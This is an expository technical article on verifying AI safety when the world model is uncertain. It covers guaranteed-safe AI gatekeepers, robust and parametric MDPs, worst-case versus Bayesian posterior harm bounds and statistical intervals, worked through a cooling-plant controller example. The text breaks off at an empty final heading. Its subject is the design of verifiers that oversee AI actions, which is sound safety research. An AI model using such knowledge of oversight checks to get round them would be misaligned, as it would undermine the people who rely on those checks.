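# Verifying AI safety when the model of the world is uncertain

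## What a safety verifier checks, and where model uncertainty enters

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or machine has a stated property. Engineers already apply it to aircraft controllers, processors and operating-system kernels. Some researchers have recently proposed extending it to AI systems that act in the world, so that a system would run, or take a given action, only after a procedure had shown that the probability of harm is low enough. Such a proof is about a mathematical description of the world. Usually several descriptions fit the evidence and give different probabilities of harm, and it is not obvious how the procedure should turn these probabilities into a yes or a no.

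### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which uses "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that rest on three components. A *world model* mathematically describes how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. A *safety specification* formally states which outcomes count as harm and how probable they may be. A *verifier* computes or bounds the probability that a policy or an action violates the specification under a world model. This check does not depend on how developers produced the AI system or whether anyone can interpret its inner workings.

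The alternative is testing, which the same authors consider insufficient for the most dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (That is a little generous, since the usual 95 per cent upper bound would be nearer three in a million.) But the inference holds only while the roads stay as they were during the test, and it fails if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. A proof also relies on assumptions about the world, but these are at least written down in the world model.

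A world model also lets a verifier prove more about a system. Without one, the verifier can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a small change to an image does not change the label. Proving that nobody gets hurt requires a description of the system's surroundings, because harm depends on what happens after the output.

The idea has received public funding through a programme at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024) set out the programme's founding thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. He asked for a bound on unsafe behaviour that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, and for a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only when it has such a bound. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would move away from building specialised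 AI systems and towards a broader mathematical toolkit. In the second version of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and dated May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees, the component that matters most here, as a research direction but acknowledges that they remain hard to construct.

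### The definition in symbols

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues make the framework precise. Let *A* be the set of actions, *S* the set of world states and *O* the set of observations. Write Δ(*X*) for the probability distributions over a set *X*, and 𝒫(*X*) for the collection of all subsets of *X*. Π is the set of all policies and *M* the set of all world models. Then:

- A policy is a function π: (*O* × *A*)* × *O* → Δ(*A*). It takes the history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action.
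- A world model is a function *m*: *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)). It takes a state and an action to a *set* of distributions over the next observation and state.
- A safety specification is a function ψ: Π × *M* → [0, 1]. It assigns one number to each pair of a policy and a world model.
- A verifier is an algorithm *V*: Π × *M* → 𝒫([0, 1]). It computes or estimates that number, and returns a set of values between 0 and 1.

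The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output lies in some permissible set. Suppose ψ is the probability of harm and anything from 0 to 0.01 is permissible. An output of 0.004 passes, and so does the interval from 0.002 to 0.006. The interval from 0.002 to 0.3 does not, even though the true value of ψ may be 0.002.

The definition contains two largely unrelated sets. The set in the world model represents uncertainty about how the environment behaves, and is called a credal set when it contains several admissible distributions. The set in the verifier's output encloses a single number, ψ(π, *m*), which the algorithm may be unable to compute exactly; the algorithm is allowed to run indefinitely, improving its estimate as it goes. If the world model contains several distributions, a policy has several harm probabilities, but ψ returns one number, so ψ must include a rule for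 reducing them to one. The definition doesn't specify this rule, and the informal version also leaves it open, allowing a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them.

World models also differ in how much anyone should trust them. Dalrymple and colleagues order them by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
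- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
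- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

A Level 5 proof covers all possible worlds, so it doesn't depend on having the right model of the world. But it can establish hardly any claims about physical consequences, because any given action ends in disaster in some possible worlds. The claims it can prove are mostly about inputs and outputs, and Dalrymple points out that these capture no physical kind of safety. The framework suggests Level 5 for a system's sensors and rules it out for social phenomena. For actions with effects in the world, the verifier has to use a narrower range of models, and somebody has to choose that range.

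They also grade verifiers, on a scale from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a human to check. For strong assurance, they want one of the top three grades. Even a proof that the probability of failure is zero holds only relative to the world model, so a better verifier can't make up for errors in that model.

### One model, one harm probability

Most of the mathematics in this area uses the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is simpler than the general world model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function *P*, which gives the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The definition also includes a reward, which a pure safety check can leave out. In the terms of the framework above, an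 MDP is a world model in which the AI system sees the state and each pair of state and action has one distribution over next states instead of a set of distributions.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may randomise. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone, with exactly one probability measure over its possible histories. A *harm event* is a set of these histories, in the simplest case all those that enter a harmful state. So a given policy and MDP determine a single harm probability.

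The calculation runs backwards from the harmful states. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability of ever reaching harm from state *s*, for a policy that picks action π(*s*) in state *s*. Set *h*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is harmful. For every other state,

*h*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) · *h*(*s′*), with the sum over all next states *s′*.

The harm probability is the equation's smallest solution, which one can find by starting from 0 everywhere outside the harmful states and applying the equation repeatedly.

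Suppose an AI controller at a cooling plant proposes to slow the pumps for an hour, then return them to full speed. Under one model, slow pumping makes the plant hot with probability 0.04 and otherwise leaves it normal. Full pumping keeps a normal plant normal, but it returns a hot plant to normal only half the time and ends in damage the other half. Then the harm probability *h* is 0.5 in the hot state and 0 in the normal state, so the proposed action has a harm probability of 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.02.

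That last step evaluates a single action, whereas the framework's formal definition applies to whole policies. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also evaluates single actions, proposing a guardrail that would run alongside the AI system and reject any candidate action whose risk is too high. The paper represents harm as a binary variable *H*, equal to 1 if harm occurs. In an MDP, the harm probability of an action is the sum, over next states, of the probability of that state times the probability of harm given that state. For the plant this gives 0.02 again. However, the 0.5 for the hot state already contains an assumption about what the controller does next. The same action would presumably have a higher probability of harm under a controller that left the pumps slow.

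A safety specification also has to define harm. The example specification in Dalrymple's thesis allows a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ that the controller harms somebody who would have come to no harm had the AI done nothing. The appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a related causal definition, under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. If the plant was going to overheat whatever the controller did, the damage counts under the plain reachability event but not under Dalrymple's specification. The plain event is enough for the questions that follow, since the problem of model uncertainty arises under all three definitions.

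### Chance, model uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty

The figure of 0.02 expresses *chance within a model*, and is calculated on the assumption that slow pumping heats the plant with probability 0.04. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether 0.04 is correct, or whether the model has the right structure at all. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the common term "epistemic" for it. Suilen and colleagues trace it to two sources. In machine learning, people estimate transition probabilities from data, and the estimates carry statistical error. In formal verification, the complete model is often too large to build, so analysts rely on samples, which also introduce statistical error.

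The two kinds of uncertainty should be kept separate, even though both are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a hundred identical plants all slow their pumps, and each independently suffers damage with probability 0.01. On average one plant fails, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Suppose instead that slow pumping is harmless with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the design has a flaw that ruins every plant. On average one plant still fails, but the probability of any failure is only 0.01, and if it happens, all hundred plants fail together. Further study can establish whether the flaw exists, but it can't remove the element of chance in the first scenario.

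In the scenario with the flaw, somebody has assigned the flaw a probability. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. In the standard example, the probability of drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls is one half, but if the urn holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A Bayesian will still assign probabilities to the possible mixtures and calculate a single probability of drawing red, while others hold that nobody knows enough to justify that number. Much of the disagreement over verifiers stems from this dispute.

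The framework accommodates both views, and it might need to because an accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every item on the list. In the cooling plant, for example, an operator might override the controller, and the designers may have no data on how often that happens. Ammann still wants a single mathematical framework for both kinds of uncertainty, a goal set out in the first thesis, so the need for one remains after two years of work on the programme.

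A model can also contain Knightian uncertainty even when each individual probability in it is well known. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents under security policies whose checks can fail, such as a detector for personal information. Suppose private data leaks only if two such checks fail on the same message, and each fails once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, the leak probability is one in ten thousand. If both checks always fail on the same messages, it is one in a hundred, and if they never fail together, it is zero. These cases are different world models, and the failure rates alone do not show which is correct. The paper's method computes an upper bound, here on the leak probability, that holds whatever the correlations are.

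### From many harm probabilities to one verdict

A policy or an action has one harm probability for each world model, but the permitted level is a single number. If the probability is below that level under every model, or above it under every model, the verdict is easy. Otherwise the verifier needs a rule for reaching a verdict, and the choice of rule can decide whether the action goes ahead.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' harm probabilities with equal weight, a correct member who foresees harm may be outweighed by a majority who do not. If it instead adopts the highest harm probability any member gives, it will not understate the true one, but its most pessimistic member gets a veto. Real theories are also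 seldom equally plausible, and it seems odd to give a veto to one that the evidence has almost refuted.

The literature describes five main rules for handling model uncertainty. A verifier can take the worst case over a declared set of models and pass an action only if it is safe enough under all of them. It can average the harm probability over the models, weighting each by its *posterior*, which is its probability given the data. It can keep only the models with enough posterior weight to be plausible and use the most cautious of these. It can replace the single posterior with a credal set, a set of probability distributions treated as admissible beliefs, and report the range of answers they give. Or it can draw a random sample of models, check each one, and bound the share of unsampled models that would fail.

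### A cooling plant with four models

We can use the cooling plant to compare these rules. Its engineers have four models, which differ only in the probability that slow pumping makes the plant hot. That probability is 0.002 in model 1, 0.008 in model 2, 0.04 in model 3 and 1 in model 4. In all four, a hot plant is damaged half the time, so the proposed action causes harm with probability 0.001, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.5 respectively. The highest permitted probability of harm is 0.01.

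Before looking at any data, the engineers give each model a prior weight of 0.25. The plant's logs include no hours of slow pumping, which would have tested the models directly, but they contain indirect evidence, such as temperatures on warm days at full speed. By Bayes' rule, a model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the data under that model. Because the priors are equal, the posterior weights depend only on how well each model predicted the logs. The logs were 60 times as probable under model 1 as under model 4.

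| Model | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Harm probability of the proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The action's risk is below the permitted level under models 1 and 2, which together have 90% of the posterior weight. The risk is twice the permitted level under model 3 and fifty times that level under model 4.

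## The worst case over a declared set of models

The strictest of the five rules takes no account of how plausible each model is. Engineers declare a set 𝒰 of world models, the *uncertainty set*. If *h*(π, *m*) is the harm probability of policy π under world model *m*, the verifier computes

max *h*(π, *m*), over all *m* in 𝒰,

and compares that number with the permitted level. For the cooling plant the maximum is 0.5, from model 4, against a limit of 0.01, so the verifier rejects the action. It makes no difference that model 4 has a posterior weight of only 0.01. Nor would it help to strike model 4 off the list, since model 3 also puts the risk above the limit.

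### The case for the worst case

The main advantage of the worst-case rule is that nobody has to supply a prior. The plant's engineers gave each model a prior weight of 0.25, largely by convention. A colleague who gave model 4 a prior weight of 0.9 and split the rest equally would have reached a posterior weight of 0.21 on it from the same logs. The colleague and the engineers would disagree about the average risk, possibly for years. Under the worst-case rule, they would reach the same verdict as long as they agreed on which models belong in the set.

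If the set contains the true environment, a policy's true harm probability can't exceed the maximum over the set. This holds for all policies at once, so any policy that passes is within the limit, even if an AI system tried thousands before finding it. If the verifier relied on a single estimated model instead, the search would favour policies whose risk that model understates.

The rule also suits Knightian uncertainty. For example, if an attacker chooses the conditions after studying the policy, the bound still holds as long as those conditions are in the set. The rule fits the guaranteed-safe framework too, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

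Someone still has to judge which models belong in the set, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a prior weight of zero.

### Robust and interval MDPs

A *robust MDP* has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but a set of transition functions instead of one. The survey by Suilen and colleagues describes it as a game between an agent, who picks actions, and an imaginary adversary called nature, who picks transition probabilities from the set to harm the agent most. The cooling plant with its four models is a particularly simple kind of robust MDP called a *multi-environment MDP*, in which nature picks one complete model from a finite list at the start and keeps to it.

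An *interval MDP* gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Its uncertainty set contains every transition function that respects these bounds and whose probabilities add up to one for each state and action. The set is usually infinite, but its description is short. The standard definition also requires the lower bound to be above zero wherever a transition exists, so that the same transitions are possible in every model. This requirement keeps the calculation tractable, though the survey cites methods that don't need it.

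Given a policy, a verifier can use a robust MDP to compute the highest harm probability over the set of models. It can also look for a *robust policy*, which makes this maximum as small as possible.

### Robust value iteration

With infinitely many models, the verifier can't calculate the harm probability under each and pick the largest. *Robust value iteration* finds the maximum without listing them, by changing one step of the backward calculation for an ordinary MDP:

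1. Set *h*(*s*) = 1 for every harmful state and 0 for every other state.
2. For each state *s* that is not harmful, take the action π(*s*) that the policy prescribes. Among all the distributions over next states that the set allows there, find the one that makes Σ *P*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) · *h*(*s′*) largest.
3. Replace *h*(*s*) with that largest sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

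Step 2 is a small optimisation problem, and for intervals one can solve it by sorting. Suppose the cooling plant has a faster pump setting that can also damage the plant at once. From the normal state, this setting leads to one of three next states, with these bounds:

| Next state | *h* | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
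| Hot | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The calculation first gives every next state its lower bound. These add up to 0.91, leaving 0.09 to distribute. It then goes through the states from the highest *h* to the lowest, raising each to its upper bound until the remainder runs out. The damaged state gets 0.04, which brings it to 0.05, and the hot state gets the last 0.05, which brings it to 0.10. The normal state stays at 0.85. The worst-case harm probability is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.10. No other permitted distribution gives a higher one, because any change would have to move probability from a more harmful state to a less harmful one. Setting both dangerous states to their upper bounds would give 0.15, but the three probabilities would then add up to more than one.

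The verifier sorts the states again in every sweep, because their order depends on the current values of *h* and may change. (The survey gives the algorithm for an adversary who minimises reward, which reverses the order.) To find a robust policy, the verifier runs step 2 for every available action and keeps the action with the smallest result.

When the calculation starts from 0, the values approach the answer from below, so a verifier that stops early will understate the risk. A second, more complicated iteration approaches the answer from above. A verifier that runs both can stop once the gap between their values is small and report the upper one.

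### Building the set from data

The engineers chose the four plant models by judgement. With test data, they could instead choose a set that contains the true probabilities with high confidence. Suppose they try slow pumping on an identical plant, and it becomes hot in 8 of 1,000 independent trials. As before, assume that a hot plant suffers damage half the time.

The usual tool is *Hoeffding's inequality*. If an outcome occurs in a share *p̂* of *n* trials, the interval

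*p̂* ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − δ, whatever that probability is. The interval can be very wide for small samples. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give the example of a die thrown five times without showing a one. At an error probability of 0.1, the chance of a one could be anything from 0 to 0.55.

A model has many transition probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them together. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the intervals' individual error probabilities (the *union bound*). We can therefore choose a total error probability and divide it among the intervals. Suppose the plant's model has ten state-action pairs, each with two possible next states, and the total error probability is 0.05. Each pair needs only one interval, because its two probabilities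 sum to one, so dividing the total equally gives each interval an error probability of 0.005.

ln(2/0.005) is about 5.99, so the half-width is √(5.99/2,000), or about 0.055. The observed share is 0.008, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.063. At the upper end, slow pumping causes harm with probability 0.5 × 0.063, or about 0.031, and the verifier rejects it. At the observed share, the harm probability would be only 0.004. If the plant kept becoming hot at the same rate, it would take about 20,800 trials to lower the upper end enough for slow pumping to pass.

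The engineers can get a much tighter bound from the same data by using the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variability of a fair coin, but an outcome seen 8 times in 1,000 varies far less. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, and its upper end is the largest probability at which so few hot plants would not be too surprising. For the same 1,000 trials and the same error of 0.005, the upper end is about 0.0196. The harm probability is then at most 0.0098, just within the limit, and slow pumping passes. Both intervals are valid, so the verdict here depends on the choice of statistical method, which the engineers should make before they see the results. Meggendorfer and colleagues found the Clopper–Pearson interval narrower than its main rival, a corrected version of the Wilson score interval, when the observed share is close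 to 0 or 1, as it is for rare routes to harm.

An alternative is to put a single margin around the whole distribution. An *L1 ball* contains every distribution whose probabilities differ from the observed shares by at most *d* in total, adding up the absolute differences. The radius usually comes from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For *k* possible next states it is

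*d* = √( 2 ln((2^*k* − 2)/δ) / *n* ).

To find the worst distribution in the ball, the verifier again sorts the next states by harm. It adds *d*/2 to the probability of the most harmful one and takes the same amount away from the others, starting with the least harmful. An L1 ball takes into account that the probabilities must add up to one, but its radius grows with the number of next states. With only two next states, the ball coincides with Hoeffding's interval, so Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer to estimate each transition separately with a sharper method.

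Intervals widen slowly as the error is divided among more pairs, because their width depends on δ only through a logarithm. A model with ten thousand pairs instead of ten would leave each an error of 0.000005, and Hoeffding's interval would be about 47 per cent wider. An action with only one possible next state needs no interval, and neither does a transition whose probability can't affect the property under test, so their share of the error can go to the other pairs. Together with the better intervals, using the model's structure in ways like these reduced the number of samples in Meggendorfer and colleagues' experiments by up to two orders of magnitude.

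*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses only the lower ends of the intervals. These add up to less than one, and the method computes the upper bound by assuming that all the remaining probability leads to the event in question. If that event is a harm, any probability the data have not determined would count as certain harm, so the bound falls only as data accumulate.

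Meggendorfer and colleagues also considered Bayesian intervals, but avoided them because they could not justify a prior for general systems. The set they recommend needs no prior, but it does need a list of the possible next states and independent trials from an environment that stays the same. Without the list, a finite number of trials can't rule out an unseen route to harm. A coin that has landed tails a thousand times may have no heads at all, or it may have a very small chance of heads, in which case heads is certain to appear eventually. Some methods instead assume that every transition that exists has at least some known minimum probability, and use part of the error budget to find out which transitions exist.

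### Checking again as the data come in

An AI system keeps producing data as it operates, and its operators will want to rerun the verifier whenever new data arrive. Doing so undermines the intervals described so far, because an error probability of 0.005 applies to an interval computed once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. An operator who recomputes the interval after every trial and stops when the result looks good has many more chances to be wrong.

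Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most published methods that alternate between sampling and checking. They prove that if the trials continue forever and the error probability is small enough, the standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper and Pearson's, will miss the true value at least once with probability one.

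Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to construct it is to test every candidate value *q* for a transition probability, using a running score that starts at 1. Before each trial, the method predicts the outcome from the earlier trials. After the trial, it multiplies the score by the predicted probability of the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under *q*. If *q* is the true value, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. So the method discards *q* once its score exceeds 1/δ, which is 200 for an error of 0.005. The remaining values form the interval, which one can inspect after every trial.

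This protection makes the intervals a little wider for any given number of trials, but the error no longer has to be divided among successive intervals as if they were separate experiments. Kueffner and colleagues divide the total error among the pairs of state and action and run one sequence for each. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of that gain comes from updating the harm bound during sampling and directing the samples to where they matter, rather than from the sequences.

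### An experiment with learned sets

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, tested how well policies computed from learned intervals perform in the environment that produced the data. They used six small simulated environments, including an aircraft avoiding a collision, a robot crossing a slippery grid with traps, and a betting game. In each, the learner collected runs, updated its model and computed a policy with the best worst-case performance. The researchers then compared the performance predicted by the learned model with the policy's actual performance in the true environment. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

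They compared four ways of learning the model. The first used single estimates of the transition probabilities, with no allowance for error. The second used intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, and the third took its margins from UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both used an error rate of 0.01. The fourth, their own, starts with a wide interval for each probability and narrows it as data arrive, but can widen it again if new data contradict it.

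The single estimates tended to overstate how well the policy performed. In a version of the betting game with a win probability of 0.2, they also led to worse policies, and it took almost 10,000 runs to recover. The three interval methods generally gave values below the policy's actual performance, as a worst-case bound should, though there were some exceptions.

The width of the intervals had a large effect on how many runs were needed. On a chain of 30 states, where a wrong action usually sends the agent back to the start, the agent found the best policy after about 100 runs with either Hoeffding intervals or the paper's own intervals, but needed more than 100,000 with UCRL2. The paper attributes this to UCRL2's broader exploration, but UCRL2's intervals were also very wide. On 30 states, its formula gives a radius at least 29 times that of a plain Hoeffding interval at the same error rate.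 That radius is meant to bound the total deviation over all next states, but the experiment applied it to each transition separately, which made the sets even larger. The comparison is therefore evidence that loose sets increase the number of runs needed, but only weak evidence against UCRL2.

In some runs, the chain's transition probabilities also changed partway through. Only the paper's own intervals adapted. Hoeffding intervals were left out of this test because their guarantee has no meaning once the underlying distribution changes. The adaptive intervals depend on a starting interval and on a setting for how strongly to trust it, so they lose some of the freedom from priors that makes the worst case attractive.

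### Rectangularity and what it costs

Robust value iteration uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This gives the correct worst case only if the set of models contains every combination of these distributions. Such a set is called *rectangular* because it is the product of one smaller set for each state-action pair, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. A weaker version of this condition requires independence only between states, so the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

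A related distinction is whether nature must use the same probabilities each time the system returns to a state or may choose again. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues trace this distinction to Iyengar and, independently, to Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005. Iyengar showed that for fully rectangular sets the worst-case value is the same either way, as long as neither player's choices depend on the history. In 2013, Wiesemann and colleagues showed how the type of rectangularity affects which kind of policy is optimal and how hard the calculation is. Without rectangularity, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general.

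The independent intervals estimated from data at each pair form a rectangular set. The probabilities in a real environment often have a common cause, so this set includes combinations that could never occur together. The worst case over the set is still an upper bound on the harm probability, but it can be far too high.

Suppose a drone has to pass through two gaps between buildings. At each gap there is a west wind with probability *p*, independently of the other gap, and *p* is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The drone crashes only if a west wind at the first gap pushes it off course and there is no west wind at the second, where the controller has corrected for one. The crash probability is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5.

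Robust value iteration starts at the second gap, where the worst case is *p* = 0.1 and the probability of no west wind is 0.9. At the first gap, the worst case is *p* = 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No single value of *p* produces this result, because west wind would have to be both common and rare. If the permitted level were 0.3, the verifier would reject a flight that is acceptable under every possible value of *p*.

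The error also compounds. If harm requires this sequence to happen three times in a row, with the same *p* throughout, the true maximum is 0.25³ (about 0.016). The rectangular answer is 0.81³ (about 0.53), 34 times as high.

### Parametric models

The natural fix is to specify how the two probabilities are related. A *parametric MDP* writes each transition probability as an expression in variables that represent the unknown quantities. Here the expressions are *p* at the first gap and 1 − *p* at the second. Choosing a value for every variable produces an ordinary MDP. The uncertainty set then contains only models in which both gaps use the same value of *p*, and the maximum is 0.25.

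In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) argue for such models with the example of a drone that carries a load across a valley. Wind affects the drone's movement in many positions, and it is unrealistic to assume that the weather varies independently between them. They make the same point about a network protocol. A channel's packet loss rate is unknown, but it is the same whether the protocol is testing the connection or sending data. A verifier that allows the rate to differ between the two may fail to prove that a good protocol works.

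Using one variable for both gaps is also an assumption, and the verifier's bound now depends on it. If the wind drops between the two gaps, *p* could be 0.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The drone would then crash with probability 0.81, more than three times the maximum under the parametric model. Only the rectangular set covers this case. Engineers should therefore link two probabilities only where they have good reason to believe there is a common cause, and leave them independent elsewhere. In Badings and colleagues' model, the valley has several zones, and the effect of the weather can differ between them.

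Even with the right relations, Badings and colleagues consider the worst case over all parameter values too pessimistic for some purposes. A drone may be able to fly safely in most weather but not in a rare storm, and a requirement that covers every kind of weather would prevent it from ever flying. They propose treating the parameters as random and estimating by sampling how often the drone can meet its specification. This reintroduces a probability distribution over models, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid.

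## The average over a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian verifier starts with a probability distribution over models. It averages the harm probability across the models, weighting each by its posterior probability, and compares the result with the permitted level. For the cooling plant, the average is 0.0086 and the limit is 0.01, so the verifier accepts the action that the worst-case rule rejected.

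### The case for averaging

Bayesians object that the worst-case rule ignores how strongly the evidence favors one model over another. The plant's logs were 60 times as probable under model 1 as under model 4, but the worst case was 0.5 both before and after anyone read them. If more logs cut model 4's weight to one in a million, the worst case would still be 0.5. The average weights each model by its posterior probability, so a model loses influence as evidence against it accumulates. This matters for an AI system with a wide range of actions, because for almost any action somebody can write down a remotely possible model in which it ends in disaster. If one such model were enough to rule out an action, the system could do very little. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) applies the same idea to robust MDPs by putting a probability distribution over the uncertainty set and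 training a policy on the average.

Consistency is another argument for using the average. Suppose an engineer accepts the plant's posterior weights and harm probabilities, and will bet at the matching odds on which model is right and on whether damage follows under each. These bets can be combined into a ticket that costs £0.0086 and pays £1 if the action causes damage. If the engineer nevertheless puts the probability of damage at 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them the ticket for £0.50 and buy the equivalent bets from them for £0.0086. The payouts cancel, so the engineer loses about £0.49 whatever happens. Any probability other than 0.0086 allows a sure loss of this kind, known as a Dutch book. The argument doesn't apply to somebody who rejects the weights, and it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

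### The posterior predictive harm probability

The formula follows from the law of total probability. Let *a* be the proposed action, *D* the data and *H* the harm variable. Then

P(*H* = 1 | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*m* | *D*) · P(*H* = 1 | *a*, *m*), with the sum over all models *m*.

The left-hand side is the *posterior predictive harm probability*. The formula assumes that once the model and the current state are known, past data give no further information about harm. It also assumes, as Bengio and colleagues note, that the proposed action is not evidence about which model is right. The second assumption could fail if the AI system has information that the verifier lacks. For example, a controller might propose slow pumping mostly when its sensors show a fault.

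| Model | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0086 |

Model 4 has a weight of only 0.01 but contributes 0.005 to the average, more than the other three models together. Averaging therefore doesn't ignore unlikely disasters. However, the verdict depends on a small weight that nobody knows precisely. If model 4's weight were 0.013, with the others reduced in proportion, the average would be just over the limit.

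For a policy with many steps, the verifier has to average the probabilities of harm under each model, not the transition probabilities. Suppose the controller slows the pumps on 100 separate occasions, each time starting from a normal plant. The probability of damage at some point is about 0.10 under model 1, 0.33 under model 2, 0.87 under model 3 and almost 1 under model 4, and the weighted average is 0.24. Averaging the transition probabilities first gives a single model in which slow pumping heats the plant with probability 0.0172, and this overestimates the probability of damage over the 100 occasions as 0.58. The same method can also underestimate risk, which is the dangerous error. It gives a probability of 0.0003 that the plant becomes hot on both of two occasions, when the correct average is 0.010, because under model 4 the plant becomes hot every time.

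The shortcut is wrong because it never updates the posterior. Overheating is certain under Model 4, so a single occasion on which the plant stays normal rules out that model and lowers the harm probability for the next occasion from 0.0086 to 0.0036. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* accounts for these updates by including the current posterior in the state. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives a calculation that uses the average transition probabilities for one step, updates the posterior on the result, and repeats. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the same construction to search for a policy most likely to meet a specification in an unknown MDP.

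### Average harm and confidence in the limit

Bayesians can make two different claims about a policy π and a limit λ. One is that the average harm probability is at most λ:

Σ P(*m* | *D*) · *h*(π, *m*) ≤ λ.

The other is that the policy probably meets the limit, meaning that the models under which it does so have a total posterior weight of at least 1 − ε:

P( *h*(π, *m*) ≤ λ | *D* ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Models 1 and 2 meet the limit of 0.01, and their combined weight is 0.90. If the engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the limit holds, they must reject the action even though its average harm is acceptable. Conversely, a policy can meet the limit with 98 per cent confidence and still have an average harm of 0.02, which is above the limit. This happens if the policy is harmless under models with a combined weight of 0.98 and certain to cause harm under the rest.

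A low enough average does guarantee confidence. By Markov's inequality, if the average is *b*, the posterior probability that the harm probability exceeds a limit λ is at most *b*/λ. For this inequality to guarantee 95 per cent confidence at a limit of 0.01, the average must be 0.0005 or less, far below the plant's 0.0086.

One way to establish the confidence claim is to find a *credible set*, a set of models with total posterior weight of at least 1 − ε, and take the worst case over it. The data and the prior determine which models are in the set. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) uses this method for physical systems whose energy function must be learned from data. A controller that satisfies the safety condition for every model in the credible set keeps the system in its safe region at all times with posterior probability at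 least 1 − ε.

### Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains

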